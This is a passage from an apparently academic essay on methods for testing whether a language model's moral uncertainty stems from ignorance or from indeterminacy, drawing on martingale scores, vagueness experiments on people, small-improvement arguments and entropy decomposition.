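A model's confidence can also rise during reasoning for reasons that have nothing to do with the merits of the case. Probability theory offers a way to detect this. Suppose someone is 60 percent confident that an act is permissible and knows that after an hour's thought they will be 80 percent confident. They have no reason to wait, because if the later confidence is justified, they can adopt it now. A rational person's present confidence therefore equals the average of the confidences they might have later, weighted by how likely each one is. This is the *martingale condition*:

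$$E[\,b_{\text{later}} \mid b_{\text{now}} = p\,] = p$$

Here *b* is the probability the person gives to "permissible", and *E* is the expected value. The rule is the same as the one for missing facts, except that possible results of reasoning replace possible facts. It rules out only changes that are predictable from the starting point, so it allows large changes of mind. For example, a model at 0.5 with an even chance of ending at 0.95 or 0.05 satisfies it.

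Across all the cases where a model starts with the same confidence, say 0.6, its average confidence after reasoning should still be 0.6. Runs on a single case can still converge. If twenty runs on one case all move from 0.5 to 0.95, the model may have found an answer that it could not have predicted. A tester can therefore detect a violation only by pooling many cases.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied this idea to six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models reasoned about forecasting questions, about whether a conference would accept a research paper, and about opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post their views and invite counterarguments. A separate judge model read each transcript and assigned a probability at each step. The researchers then fitted a line to the changes:

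$$b_{\text{later}} - b_{\text{now}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b_{\text{now}} + \varepsilon$$

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, and ε is the part of each change that the line doesn't explain. If the martingale condition holds, the slope should be zero. A positive slope means that the higher a model's initial confidence in an answer, the more that confidence tends to rise.

When a single model reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.103 for the ChangeMyView opinions and 0.037 for forecasting. Telling the models to question their own views made little difference on the ChangeMyView opinions. DeepSeek R1, which was built for long reasoning, scored lower than the others on these opinions (about 0.05), but the researchers did not study such models systematically.

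These scores are for one step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over many steps. Suppose each step moves a verdict away from 0.5 by a tenth of its current distance. A run that starts at 0.55 will reach about 0.63 after ten steps and 0.84 after twenty, while a run that starts at 0.45 will drift just as far the other way. Small accidental differences at the start can therefore grow into firm but opposed verdicts. If every run happens to start with the same slight leaning, the runs will appear to converge.

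A predictable drift shows that something is wrong, but the fault may lie in the model's quick verdicts rather than its reasoning. If those verdicts lean the right way but too weakly, sound reasoning will predictably strengthen them. In forecasting, where events later revealed the answers, He and colleagues found that larger violations went with less accurate predictions, which suggests that the drift was harmful there. Nobody can run this check on opinions about values. The score also depends on a judge model, which gave its own assessment of the question after reading each step. It therefore measures how far the reasoning would persuade a reader, which may differ from the confidence of the model doing the reasoning.

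A slope of zero would not rule out bias either. If training has made a model tend to end on "impermissible", reasoning might lower every verdict by 0.1, whatever its starting point. That drift is predictable, but it appears in β₀ and leaves the slope at zero. A tendency to end on "there are good points on both sides" would instead pull every verdict toward the middle and make the slope negative. For moral questions, the tester should therefore check the average change as well as the slope.

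### An answer found or a default restored

Even if the runs converge without signs of entrenchment, the model may not have worked out an answer. Training may have given it a default verdict for such cases, which it sometimes misses in a quick reply but returns to when it reasons longer. In the invented example above, convergence was good evidence because the model seldom converged on indeterminate questions. If a trained default made it converge on 40 percent of those too, convergence would be no evidence. Madur raises a related problem with well-known dilemmas such as the trolley problem, where agreement may come from the model remembering what philosophers have written.

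Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, show how a model's answers can stabilize without the model discovering anything. They repeatedly told Zephyr-7B, a small model, to improve its answers, using general instructions such as to avoid stereotypes. On multiple-choice questions about social bias, performance reached its best level in the first round and stayed there. When the task was to make text less toxic, performance leveled off after about six rounds. The model's uncertainty also fell over successive rounds.

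In the toxicity task, the researchers also tried immoral instructions. An internal measure of toxicity then settled at a toxic level, and it rose immediately when an immoral instruction interrupted a series of moral ones. The instructions determined where the model settled. These tasks have an obvious goal and are not moral dilemmas, but they show that stable answers and falling uncertainty do not establish that reasoning found the answer. A tester should therefore ask the model only to continue reasoning, without hinting at what a better answer would look like.

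Reading the transcripts may not reveal a default. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that models justified their answers to six different dilemmas in nearly the same way. Their average scores on a scale of moral development stages ranged only from 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. The researchers conclude that the output depends on training and not on the problem. The scores don't fully support that conclusion, because two people can defend opposite verdicts at the same stage. But the similarity of the scores does make a sophisticated justification weak evidence that the model has worked through the particular case.

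The point at which the verdict becomes fixed is more informative. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) interrupted models as they reasoned about dilemmas involving honesty and made them answer at the end of a sentence. The models had decided long before they finished reasoning. Reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more likely to choose honestly, but the amount of reasoning allowed made almost no difference. This looks more like a default taking effect than a long argument reaching its conclusion, although a model could also find an answer early and spend the rest of its time checking it. In the long-argument case, a verdict already fixed after two sentences can't depend on all twelve steps.

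A tester can learn more by starting the runs from opposing draft verdicts. A third of the runs begin with a draft that calls the amputation permissible, a third with one that calls it impermissible, and a third with no draft. The tester tells the model that the draft may be wrong and asks it to examine the draft. If the runs with drafts end on the verdicts they started with, the model is defending whatever verdict it was given, and any agreement among the runs without a draft may come from a shared first leaning. If all three groups end on the same verdict, the starting point did not determine the result.

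The debates that Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash provide a rough version of this, because the two models initially disagreed on 46.4 percent of the posts. They resolved more than 60 percent of those disagreements within four rounds. But GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 0.6 percent of the 1,000 debates, compared with 41.2 percent for Gemini, so nearly all the agreement came from Gemini changing its verdict.

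GPT-4.1 stuck to its own verdict in some settings but not others. When the models answered in turn, its debates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended in the first round nearly 90 percent of the time if Claude went first, but only 40 percent of the time if GPT-4.1 did. Agreement between models that can see each other's answers may therefore reflect deference. A model could also defer to a draft, so the tester should vary how the prompt introduces it, for example as the model's own first attempt or as a stranger's opinion.

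Starting the runs from opposed positions still can't show whether the model found the answer or has a strong default, because either could bring all the runs to the same verdict. To tell these apart, the tester can change a fact on which the argument depends. Suppose that in the long-argument case, the amputation is impermissible only because the man lied on his application and his fraud releases the other members from their promise. In a second version he told the truth, so the correct verdict is "permissible". A model that follows the argument should converge on "impermissible" in the first version and "permissible" in the second, while a model that falls back on a rule against operating on anyone who refuses will converge on "impermissible" in both.

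## Direct questions, combined claims and small improvements

A model that reaches the right verdict in both versions of the long-argument case has probably worked out the answer. But in the mid-series case, the verdict may stay in the middle no matter how many facts the model gets or how long it reasons. The question may then be too hard for the model or have no determinate answer, and asking for the verdict again won't show which.

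A tester can instead ask the model why it is undecided, ask about two moral claims together, ask whether an act is both permissible and not permissible, or slightly improve one of two options and record which one the model chooses. No published experiment appears to have used the last three on a language model with moral cases. The evidence for them comes from philosophical arguments and from experiments on people, most of which used words such as "tall" and "rich".

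### Asking why the model is undecided

The tester can let the model choose among three explanations:

1. A missing fact about the case would settle the question.
2. The facts are complete, and more thought would settle the question.
3. Neither more facts nor more thought would settle the question.

The third explanation avoids the phrase "no answer" so that a model that has learned to defend epistemicism can still choose it. The model should choose the first explanation in the missing-consent case, the second in the long-argument case and the third in the mid-series case. None of the three explanations fits the coin-toss case, where the act is plainly wrong, so the tester should also let the model reply that the question is already settled.

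People use distinctions like these when a questionnaire offers them. In one experiment reported in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, by Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach, 350 Canadian students imagined a woman, Susan, who falls somewhere between women who are clearly rich and women who are clearly not. They then chose one of six descriptions of the sentence "Susan is rich". Half of the students had "heavy" instead of "rich".

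| Description of the sentence | Students who chose it |
|---|---|
| Not true, but also not false | 30% |
| Partially true and partially false | 22% |
| False | 20% |
| True or false, but I don't know which | 12% |
| Both true and false | 9% |
| True | 8% |

Only about one student in eight gave the answer an epistemicist would give. Even those students may not have been thinking of a hidden boundary, because the description left out how much money Susan has. "I don't know which" is also the right answer for someone who thinks her bank balance would settle the matter. To avoid this ambiguity, a tester should state every relevant fact in the mid-series case and offer a separate answer option for missing facts.

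The wording of the labels also matters. Alxatib and Pelletier point out in *The Psychology of Vagueness* that "can't tell" could mean that the sentence has some third status between true and false, or that it is true or false and the speaker doesn't know which. A reviewer of their paper suggested that people may avoid the phrase because it sounds like giving up. Testers should therefore try several wordings of each explanation, as with the verdict itself. They should also collect free-form answers, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models seldom ask for more information when they have to pick a label.

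A model may also have learned to write "neither facts nor thought would settle this" about anything controversial. Testers can detect this habit with two kinds of control question: a heated moral dispute that depends on a fact the description omits, and a long problem with a known answer, such as the contract with a dozen interacting clauses. If the model chooses the third explanation for these too, testers can learn very little from its choice in the amputation case.

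The tester can check the first two explanations by adding whichever fact the model names or by letting it reason at length. The third is harder to check because it predicts only that nothing will work.

### Two claims at once

Another test uses a theory of partial belief from Stephen Schiffer's book *The Things We Mean* and does not rely on the model's account of its own state. Wright (2006), in *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, and MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, explain and criticize the theory.

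Schiffer distinguishes two kinds of partial belief. Someone who lacks some information but thinks it likely that they left their glasses at the office has a *standard partial belief*. Someone who can clearly see a man's thinning hair but is torn over whether he is bald has a *vagueness-related partial belief*. In Wright's example, each soldier in a parade is slightly shorter than the one before. An observer becomes less and less confident that the soldiers are tall, but it would be odd to say that each one is less *likely* to be tall than the last, as if there were some further fact about their tallness to discover.

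According to Schiffer, the two kinds of belief combine differently. MacFarlane illustrates this with two coins. If both are fair and someone is about to toss them, you should believe to degree 0.5 that the first will land heads and to degree 0.5 that the second will land tails. You should believe that both will happen only to degree 0.25. Now suppose that the first coin is borderline shiny and the second is borderline old. If you half-believe that the first is shiny and half-believe that the second is old, it does not seem irrational to half-believe that the first is shiny and the second is old. For two independent claims *A* and *B*, the two rules are

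$$b(A \wedge B) = b(A) \times b(B) \quad \text{(standard)}$$

$$b(A \wedge B) = \min[\,b(A),\, b(B)\,] \quad \text{(vagueness-related)}$$

where *b* is the degree of belief and ∧ means "and".

To apply this to morality, a tester could pair the mid-series amputation with the case of Darryl, the father who looks away from his two-year-old for 30 seconds. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 that each act is permissible. In a new conversation, the tester then asks for the probability that both are. If the model treats the two questions as having answers it doesn't know, it should give about 0.25. If its attitude is the kind Schiffer describes, it should give about 0.5. With a third such case, the predicted answers would be about 0.125 and 0.5, which are easier to tell apart.

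The standard prediction depends on the two claims being independent, which is difficult to arrange with moral claims. Without independence, the laws of probability require only that

$$\max[\,0,\, b(A) + b(B) - 1\,] \;\le\; b(A \wedge B) \;\le\; \min[\,b(A),\, b(B)\,]$$

For two claims at 0.5, this allows any value from 0 to 0.5. If a model gives equal probability to a permissive moral theory that allows both acts and a strict one that forbids both, it should give 0.5 to the combined claim, even though it is only ignorant of which theory is correct. The tester can check for such a connection by asking the model to assume the amputation is permissible and then judge Darryl. If the verdict on Darryl rises well above 0.5, the two claims are not independent and the tester needs a different pair.

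A model may also be bad at judging claims joined by "and", whatever their subject. The tester should therefore include two precise claims that the descriptions don't settle, such as that the surgeon was born in the first half of the year and that Darryl was. Each has a probability of about 0.5, and both together about 0.25. If the model gives 0.45 to the combined birthday claim, then giving 0.45 to the combined moral claim isn't evidence of a special attitude to vagueness. This control also detects a model that answers yes or no at random, because it would say yes to any combined claim about half the time.

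The opposite error is also possible, because a model trained on many probability textbooks may multiply 0.5 by 0.5 whenever it is asked for a number. A stated 0.25 is therefore weak evidence that the model treats the amputation question as having an unknown answer. Asking many times for only a yes or no and counting the replies makes rote arithmetic less likely.

### Problems with Schiffer's rules

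Schiffer's rules for vagueness-related belief also have strange consequences. In an example MacFarlane adapts, Tek and Tim are both borderline tall, and Tek is the taller man. Suppose you believe to degree 0.5 that Tek is tall and to degree 0.4 that Tim is. Then you also believe to degree 0.5 that Tek is *not* tall. By the minimum rule, "Tim is tall and Tek is tall" and "Tim is tall and Tek is not tall" both get 0.4. But the second claim is absurd, since the shorter man can't be tall if the taller man isn't.

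The amputation series gives the same result. Suppose a model assigns 0.4 to the claim that the amputation is permissible for 900 lives and 0.5 to the claim that it is permissible for 1,000. Schiffer's rule would then assign 0.4 to the claim that the surgeon may operate for 900 lives but not for 1,000. A value near zero is sensible here, and is not evidence that the model treats the boundary as hidden. The test should use pairs such as the amputation and Darryl, where neither verdict constrains the other.

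The rules also fail when a case is vague and the person lacks a fact about it. Schiffer allows a person to have both standard and vagueness-related partial beliefs in the same claim, as long as the two degrees for the claim and the two for its negation sum to 1. In one of MacFarlane's examples, John doesn't know how much hair Frank has. He thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Frank has none, a 20 percent chance that he has 5,000 hairs, and a 60 percent chance that he has one of two borderline amounts. Schiffer's method gives John standard beliefs of 0.2 that Frank is bald and 0.2 that he isn't, with vagueness-related beliefs of 0.39 and 0.21. The corresponding figures for "Mary is tall" are 0.3, 0.3, 0.26 and 0.14. MacFarlane then applies the rules that Schiffer seems to use to "Frank is bald and Mary is tall" and its negation. The four results are 0.06, 0.44, 0.26 and 0.21, which sum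 to 0.97 instead of the required 1.

A description that says an amputation would save "many people" also mixes ignorance with indeterminacy, because it omits the number and the boundary is vague. Schiffer's theory makes no reliable prediction for such mixed cases, so the tester should use fully described ones. MacFarlane still finds the basic idea of two kinds of partial belief compelling, but thinks it needs better rules.

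Wright doubts that this kind of belief can explain what vagueness is. He invents the word "schmall", which applies to anyone under five foot six and nobody over six feet, with no rule for anyone in between. If someone partly believed that Tim, who is five foot ten, is schmall, they would also not multiply their degrees of belief when combining that claim with a similar one, although "schmall" is incompletely defined rather than vague. This objection matters little for a moral test, because a gap in the meaning of "permissible" would also be a form of indeterminacy.

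Wright's other objection matters more to a tester. A neurological disorder could in principle give someone a vagueness-related belief that it will snow tomorrow, so Schiffer has to add that the concept itself must produce the belief. But then some feature of the concept explains the belief, and the belief can't be what makes the concept vague. A tester doesn't need to resolve that dilemma, because the test only requires the belief to be a symptom of indeterminacy. The snow example still matters, because a language model could fail to multiply for reasons unrelated to vagueness, so the test needs a control such as the birthdays.

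Wright adds that if Schiffer is right about how people think, epistemicists have a serious problem. They hold that someone unsure whether a man is bald is in the same position as someone unsure whether he has fewer than 7,000 hairs, and that both should follow the standard rule.

### Permissible and not permissible

The minimum rule makes a more striking prediction when a claim is combined with its own negation. If a model gives 0.5 to "the amputation is permissible" and 0.5 to "the amputation is not permissible", the rule gives 0.5 to both together. Probability theory gives a contradiction 0, regardless of any assumptions about independence. To test this, the tester can ask the model whether the amputation is both permissible and not permissible. Philosophers call a contradiction about a borderline case a *borderline contradiction*.

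Experiments on whether ordinary speakers accept these sentences grew out of a dispute about whether people treat vagueness as ignorance. In *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates*, Bonini, Osherson and colleagues (1999) argued that people do. In one study, 52 Italian students gave the smallest height that makes it true to say that a man is "tall", and 56 others gave the greatest height that makes it false. The averages were 179.6 and 164.1 centimeters, a gap of about 15 centimeters. The researchers found a similar gap when they asked about being at least as tall as the average 30-year-old Italian, which has an exact boundary that few people know. They concluded that people think "tall" has a sharp boundary too, and name heights safely on one side of it because they are unsure where it is.

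Serchuk and colleagues attribute the gap to the question's wording. The students had to fill in a height such that any man at least that tall can truly be called "tall". Someone who puts the boundary at 170 can truthfully write 180, or even 500. Canadian students given the same wording in English also produced a gap for "tall", with averages of 182.5 and 177.3 centimeters. When the question asked only for the smallest height at which a man is still tall, or the greatest at which he isn't, the order reversed and the averages were 166.9 and 173.5. The 173.5 average has a standard deviation of 68 centimeters, so its exact value means little. For "old" and "long", the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

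Serchuk and colleagues don't think any version of this experiment can support a theory of vagueness. Asking for "the smallest height" presupposes that there is one, and every theory can explain the answers whether they leave a gap, overlap or do neither. The same objection would apply to asking a model, in separate conversations, for the smallest number of lives that makes the amputation permissible and the largest number that leaves it impermissible. A gap between the two answers might only show that the model gives cautious numbers.

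Alxatib and Pelletier asked about individual cases instead. They showed 76 students in Canada a picture of five men in a police line-up, ranging in height from five foot four to six foot six, and had them mark four sentences about each man as true, false or "can't tell". The table gives the answers for the man in the middle, who was five foot eleven.

| Sentence | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
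| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

More students accepted "tall and not tall" than rejected it. Fewer accepted it for the other four men. Alxatib and Pelletier argue that this pattern is hard to explain if people believe in a hidden boundary, because someone who wanted a safe answer would choose "can't tell" and reject the contradiction.

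The researchers think the students who accepted "tall and not tall" were describing a borderline case rather than believing a contradiction. About a third of these students had marked both "tall" and "not tall" as false, while only one had marked both as true. They suggest that people normally take "he is tall" to mean that he is tall by every reasonable standard, which a man of five foot eleven is not. On that reading, "tall and not tall" could never be true of anybody, so people take it to mean something weaker, that he is tall by some standards and not by others.

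The students who imagined Susan were less willing to accept a contradiction. Serchuk and colleagues found that 56 percent of them called "Susan is rich and Susan is not rich" false, and 19 percent called it true. (The paper's text attributes the 19 percent to the answer "both true and false", but its table shows that 6 percent chose that answer.) Part of the difference may come from offering six answers instead of three. The researchers also point out that Susan was only described, while the man in the line-up was visible. Moral cases for a language model are nearly always descriptions, so the Susan experiment may be the closer guide.

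### What agreement with a contradiction means

In *Contradictions at the borders*, Ripley (2011) showed 149 American students seven pairs of a circle and a square, with the circle far from the square in the first pair and touching it in the last. Each student rated how strongly they agreed with one sentence for all seven pairs, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). For some students the sentence was "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square". Just over half of the students gave their highest ratings to pairs in the middle and lower ones toward both ends. Another 14 gave every pair a 1, as someone who rejects all contradictions would.

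The average rating for each pair is misleading because students disagreed about which pair was the most borderline. No pair averaged above 4.1, close to the midpoint of the scale and consistent with the half-belief that the minimum rule predicts. But students' highest ratings averaged 5.3, and the most common was 7. A tester should likewise look at each of a model's runs along the amputation series separately before averaging, because the borderline cases may fall at different points in different runs.

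Ripley also tested whether students were changing the meaning of "near" halfway through the sentence. The word "you" can work this way. "Mona sees you, and Louie sees you" can refer to two people if the speaker turns from one to the other, but "Mona sees you, and Louie does too" can't. If "near" behaved like "you", agreement should fall for "The circle both is and isn't near the square", which uses the word only once, but it did not fall significantly. Ripley thinks two explanations remain stronger than the rest. People may judge each half of the sentence separately, by standards that shift in between, or the contradictions may be true, as he argues elsewhere.

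Neither Ripley nor Alxatib and Pelletier asked participants about a precise fact they didn't know, so it is unclear whether people accept these contradictions because a case is borderline or because it is difficult. The jar of marbles would be a suitable control for a model. If the model agrees that a jar "does and doesn't hold more than a thousand marbles", it is using the phrase to mean "hard to say", and its agreement about the amputation could reflect ignorance.

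Moral words need a further control because people often say "It's both right and wrong" to mean that an act is good in one respect and bad in another, which can be true even when the act's overall status is clear. For example, taking an unwilling woman's arm to save a billion people still does her a terrible wrong, and a model might call it "both" for that reason. The tester should ask whether the act is permissible *all things considered*, and check that agreement with the contradiction is low both when the act saves one life and when it saves a billion. In the missing-consent case, a model might agree because the act is permissible if she consented and impermissible if she didn't, so its explanation is worth reading.

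The tester learns nothing when a model rejects the contradiction in every case. Its answers may reflect a view that every amputation is either permissible or not, or just a rule learned from logic textbooks that any sentence of the form "A and not A" is false.

### Small improvements

In the last test, the model chooses between two options instead of giving a verdict. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. Rosa is younger, Karl has more children who depend on him, and the model chooses each of them about half the time. The tester then improves Rosa's claim slightly, for example by saying that she now drinks one fewer glass of wine a week.

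If the two patients were exactly tied, any improvement should break the tie, just as one extra coin makes one of two equal piles of money worth more. But there may be no exact rate for trading years of life against the needs of dependents. In that case, Rosa and Karl may not be precisely comparable, and the glass of wine need not make Rosa the better choice. Philosophers use this *small-improvement argument* to show that two options can fail to be exactly equal even when neither is better.

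It matters whether the tester measures what the model believes or what it chooses. Imagine two sealed boxes of money. You know only that the difference between them is somewhere from $1,000 in favor of the left box to $1,000 in favor of the right, with every amount equally likely. Someone puts another $10 in the left box. The probability that the left box now holds more is

$$\frac{1000 + 10}{2000} = 0.505$$

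so your belief about which box is better has hardly moved. The same would be true if the options were not precisely comparable. But your choice should change completely. The left box is now worth $10 more on average, so you should take it every time.

An epistemicist can use the boxes to answer the small-improvement argument. If there is a hidden fact about whether Rosa or Karl has the stronger claim, people should remain unsure of it after a tiny improvement to Rosa's claim, so their continued hesitation doesn't show that the two claims are incomparable. Choices are more informative. If people are merely ignorant of the fact, the improvement should tip their choice towards Rosa, at least if they were evenly balanced before and go by expected value.

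An epistemicist has further replies if the improvement does not settle the choice. The chooser may have had a slight preference for Karl that outweighed a glass of wine. They may also not know how to calculate expected value across rival moral theories, since philosophers dispute whether different theories measure value on a common scale. The second reply applies to moral ignorance in general, so the test is better at separating incomparability from factual ignorance than from moral ignorance.

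An inconsistent model may also ignore the improvement. To detect this, the tester should offer a choice between the improved Rosa and a patient identical to the original Rosa.

| Why the model splits between Rosa and Karl | Improved Rosa or Karl | Improved Rosa or original Rosa |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tie | Improved Rosa | Improved Rosa |
| Missing fact that could favor either equally | Improved Rosa | Improved Rosa |
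| Moral ignorance | Improved Rosa, if the model goes by expected value | Improved Rosa |
| Not precisely comparable | May stay split | Improved Rosa |
| Inconsistency | May stay split | May stay split |

The tester also has to present the improvement as an addition. Suppose two heaps of mixed coins have the same total value, and then one gains a penny. Someone who only glances at them afterwards will not notice the difference and may still choose either. If they are told that the heaps looked equally good before the penny was added to one, they have a reason to take that one. A model that sees only the final description of Rosa is like the person who glances, so its split could reflect limited calculation instead of incomparability. The tester can avoid this by describing the two patients, stipulating that someone finds their claims evenly balanced, and then mentioning the improvement.

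The experiments of Dickerson and colleagues show that the choice of improvement matters. Nine of their 14 pairs of patients differed in only one respect, like the improved and the original Rosa. The models generally favored younger patients and lighter drinkers, as most people did, but were much less predictable about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent. An extra child would therefore be a poor improvement to use when testing these models, while drinking a little less alcohol should work. The experiments also kept each model's earlier answers in the conversation, whereas a small-improvement test should start a new conversation for every choice.

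Finding suitable pairs may be the hardest step, because the test as described needs a pair on which the model's choices are split. These 2024 and 2025 models chose the same patient nearly every time.

### Offering a coin flip

A tester could let the model decide by coin flip. Someone who thinks two patients are exactly tied can accept the flip at first, but should refuse it once Rosa's claim improves, because they now have a reason to choose her. Someone who thinks the patients are not precisely comparable can still accept it even after the improvement.

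Dickerson and colleagues found that models rarely chose the coin flip, unlike people. That doesn't establish that the models ranked one patient's claim above the other's. Further training on a small number of human decisions made a model express indecision more often, though still not in the same pattern as people, so how often a model chooses the coin flip depends partly on its training examples. Choosing it is also ambiguous, because some people think a lottery is the fairest way to allocate a kidney even when they have a clear preference.

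A definite choice is also compatible with indeterminacy. In Williams's example, a man has half promised Mary his vote. If nothing settles whom he should vote for, he may just pick someone. A model that has to name a patient may also just pick, and it may choose the same patient every time out of habit, as a person might always put on the left shoe first.

Small improvements can help even when the model's choices aren't split. If the model always chooses Karl, the tester can improve Rosa's claim by one glass of wine. If the model then chooses Rosa every time, its preference for Karl was only a tie-breaker or, at most, very slight. If it still chooses Karl, the tester can keep improving Rosa's claim until the choice changes, then return to her original claim and improve Karl's until no further change could matter to a reasonable judge. A model that keeps choosing Karl despite large improvements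 to Rosa's claim probably treats his claim as stronger rather than choosing him out of habit.

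## Statistical methods for splitting a model's uncertainty

The tests so far change the question or ask a new one. A tester can also keep the question fixed and compare several versions of the model. Every version might give "yes" a probability near 50 percent for the mid-series amputation, or half might give a firm yes and half a firm no. These two cases seem different, although the average is 50 percent in both.

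Statisticians use comparisons like this to divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from what the model has not learned, so more knowledge would remove it. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in what the model is predicting, so it would remain no matter how much the model learned. For example, someone who picks up an unfamiliar die may have epistemic uncertainty about whether it is loaded. Once they know it is fair, their uncertainty about the next roll is aleatoric.

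### Splitting the entropy

The versions, or *variants*, could be copies of a model trained separately from different random starting points. If the training data determine the answer to a question, the copies should all reach that answer, so disagreement among them suggests that the data don't determine it. Training a large language model several times is very expensive, so researchers usually use a substitute, such as a few different models.

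Suppose variant *m* gives "permissible" the probability $p_m$, and $\bar p$ is the average over *M* variants. The standard split is

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

The left side is the total entropy. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual variants, which researchers usually treat as aleatoric. The second term, *I*, is the *mutual information* between the answer and the variant, which they treat as epistemic. It measures how much easier an answer is to predict once you know which variant gave it. This is the earlier formula for separating uncertainty within a wording from disagreement between wordings, with variants in place of wordings.

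| Verdicts of two variants | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0 and 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

All the uncertainty counts as aleatoric when both variants give yes a probability of 0.5, because knowing which variant produced the answer doesn't help you predict it. If one variant always outputs no and the other always outputs yes, the variant determines the answer, so the uncertainty is counted as entirely epistemic.

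Each of the four amputation cases could produce either high or low mutual information, so treating high values as ignorance and low values as indeterminacy may not work as a test for the mid-series case.

| Case | Why every variant might give 0.5 | Why the variants might split between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing consent | None of them can tell whether she agreed | Some assume that she agreed and others that she refused |
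| Long argument | None of them has worked out the answer | Each makes a different confident guess |
| Middle of the series | They all treat the case as borderline | Each draws the line at a different number of lives |
| Coin toss | They all answer at random | Some favor the first option and others the second |

The split shows whether the uncertainty lies within the variants or between them. To find its cause, the tester still has to add facts, allow more reasoning or reword the question.

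### What counts as irreducible

The missing-consent case also shows a problem with the definitions. More training would never teach a model whether this particular woman agreed, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric, yet one added sentence saying whether she did would remove it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues make a similar point about coin tosses in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025). Someone who knew the exact physical state of the coin could predict the result better than chance, even though people usually treat a toss as random. They conclude that whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric depends on which experiments are available. Aleatoric uncertainty therefore corresponds to a case that is borderline only relative to the methods tried.

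Researchers also disagree on the labels. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that one clarification-based method uses "aleatoric" for the uncertainty that a clarification would remove. In another method, which varies the worked examples in the prompt, "epistemic" means the uncertainty that remains whichever examples the model sees. A tester who reads that a model's moral uncertainty is mostly aleatoric therefore needs to check what the researchers varied and which term of the formula they called aleatoric.

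### Aleatoric uncertainty is not indeterminacy

Aleatoric uncertainty differs from indeterminacy, even with consistent labels. The two are easy to confuse because inquiry is supposed to remove neither. The difference is clearest in factual questions, where researchers can say what the irreducible uncertainty consists of.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define both kinds of uncertainty by comparing a model's probabilities, *p*, with a true distribution over answers, *p*\*:

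$$\text{total} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{D(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the entropy of the true distribution, *p*\*, and the epistemic part measures how far the model's distribution is from *p*\*. One of the researchers' questions asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, the three things a fire needs: heat, fuel and oxygen. They estimated *p*\* by counting how often Wikipedia states each fact, and got counts of 31, 32 and 25. The entropy of that distribution is about 1.58 bits, almost the maximum for three answers. But the question is not indeterminate, because all three answers are plainly correct.

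For other factual questions, the irreducible part of the uncertainty may reflect a spread of real outcomes, as with the die, or several readings of the same words. A moral question about one fully described act has no such spread, but people judge the act differently, and a distribution estimated from text would record those differences.

Suppose a model has learned only from the writings of a slaveholding society, and 90 percent of the passages that judge slavery call it permissible. A model that gives "permissible" a probability of 0.9 matches those writings perfectly. If *p*\* comes from the text, the model has 0.47 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty at all, so it appears to have nothing left to learn. If *p*\* instead puts all the probability on the correct answer, "impermissible", the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is

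$$D(p^* \,\|\, p) = -\log_2 0.1 \approx 3.32 \text{ bits}$$

Both calculations use the same model and the same verdict. If most writers missed a moral truth, the model's uncertainty about it looks irreducible in the first calculation and like severe ignorance in the second.

Contested questions cause the same problem. If writers divide evenly over an act, the text gives 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty whether or not the question has a determinate answer. If the question has no determinate answer, as in the middle of the series, it is also unclear what *p*\* should be, because a true probability of one half describes something that comes out each way half the time, like a fair coin, rather than an act that is neither determinately permissible nor determinately impermissible.

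Tomov and colleagues have a reason to rely on text for factual questions. They argue that an ideal model with unlimited data would match the distribution of its training text, though they concede that nobody has shown that language models do this. They did not propose their method for moral questions, where the same reasoning implies that unlimited data would teach a model what people say about morality.

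They also prove that a model's probabilities alone cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. On a yes-or-no question, the true distribution might match the model's probabilities exactly, in which case the epistemic uncertainty is zero. But the model must give at least one answer a probability of 0.5 or less, and if that answer is certain to be true, the epistemic uncertainty is at least 1 bit. Both cases are possible whatever probabilities the model gives, so no calculation from those probabilities alone can determine which one holds.

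Adding variants does not solve the problem. If one variant assigns an answer probability 0 and the other assigns it 1, the mutual information is at its maximum, but their average of 0.5 could match the true distribution exactly, even though each variant would be badly wrong by itself. If both assign it 0.5, the mutual information is zero, but the question could have a definite answer that neither has learned.

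### A study of 32 models

Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, applied entropy measures to trolley-type cases. They asked 32 open models which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. The scenarios covered nine moral dimensions, such as more lives against fewer, young against old, and humans against pets, with 1,000 random scenarios for each. The researchers started each reply with the word "Case" and read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. If *p* is the probability of the preferred option, their measure of confidence is

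$$(2p - 1)^2$$

which is 0 for an even split and 1 for certainty.

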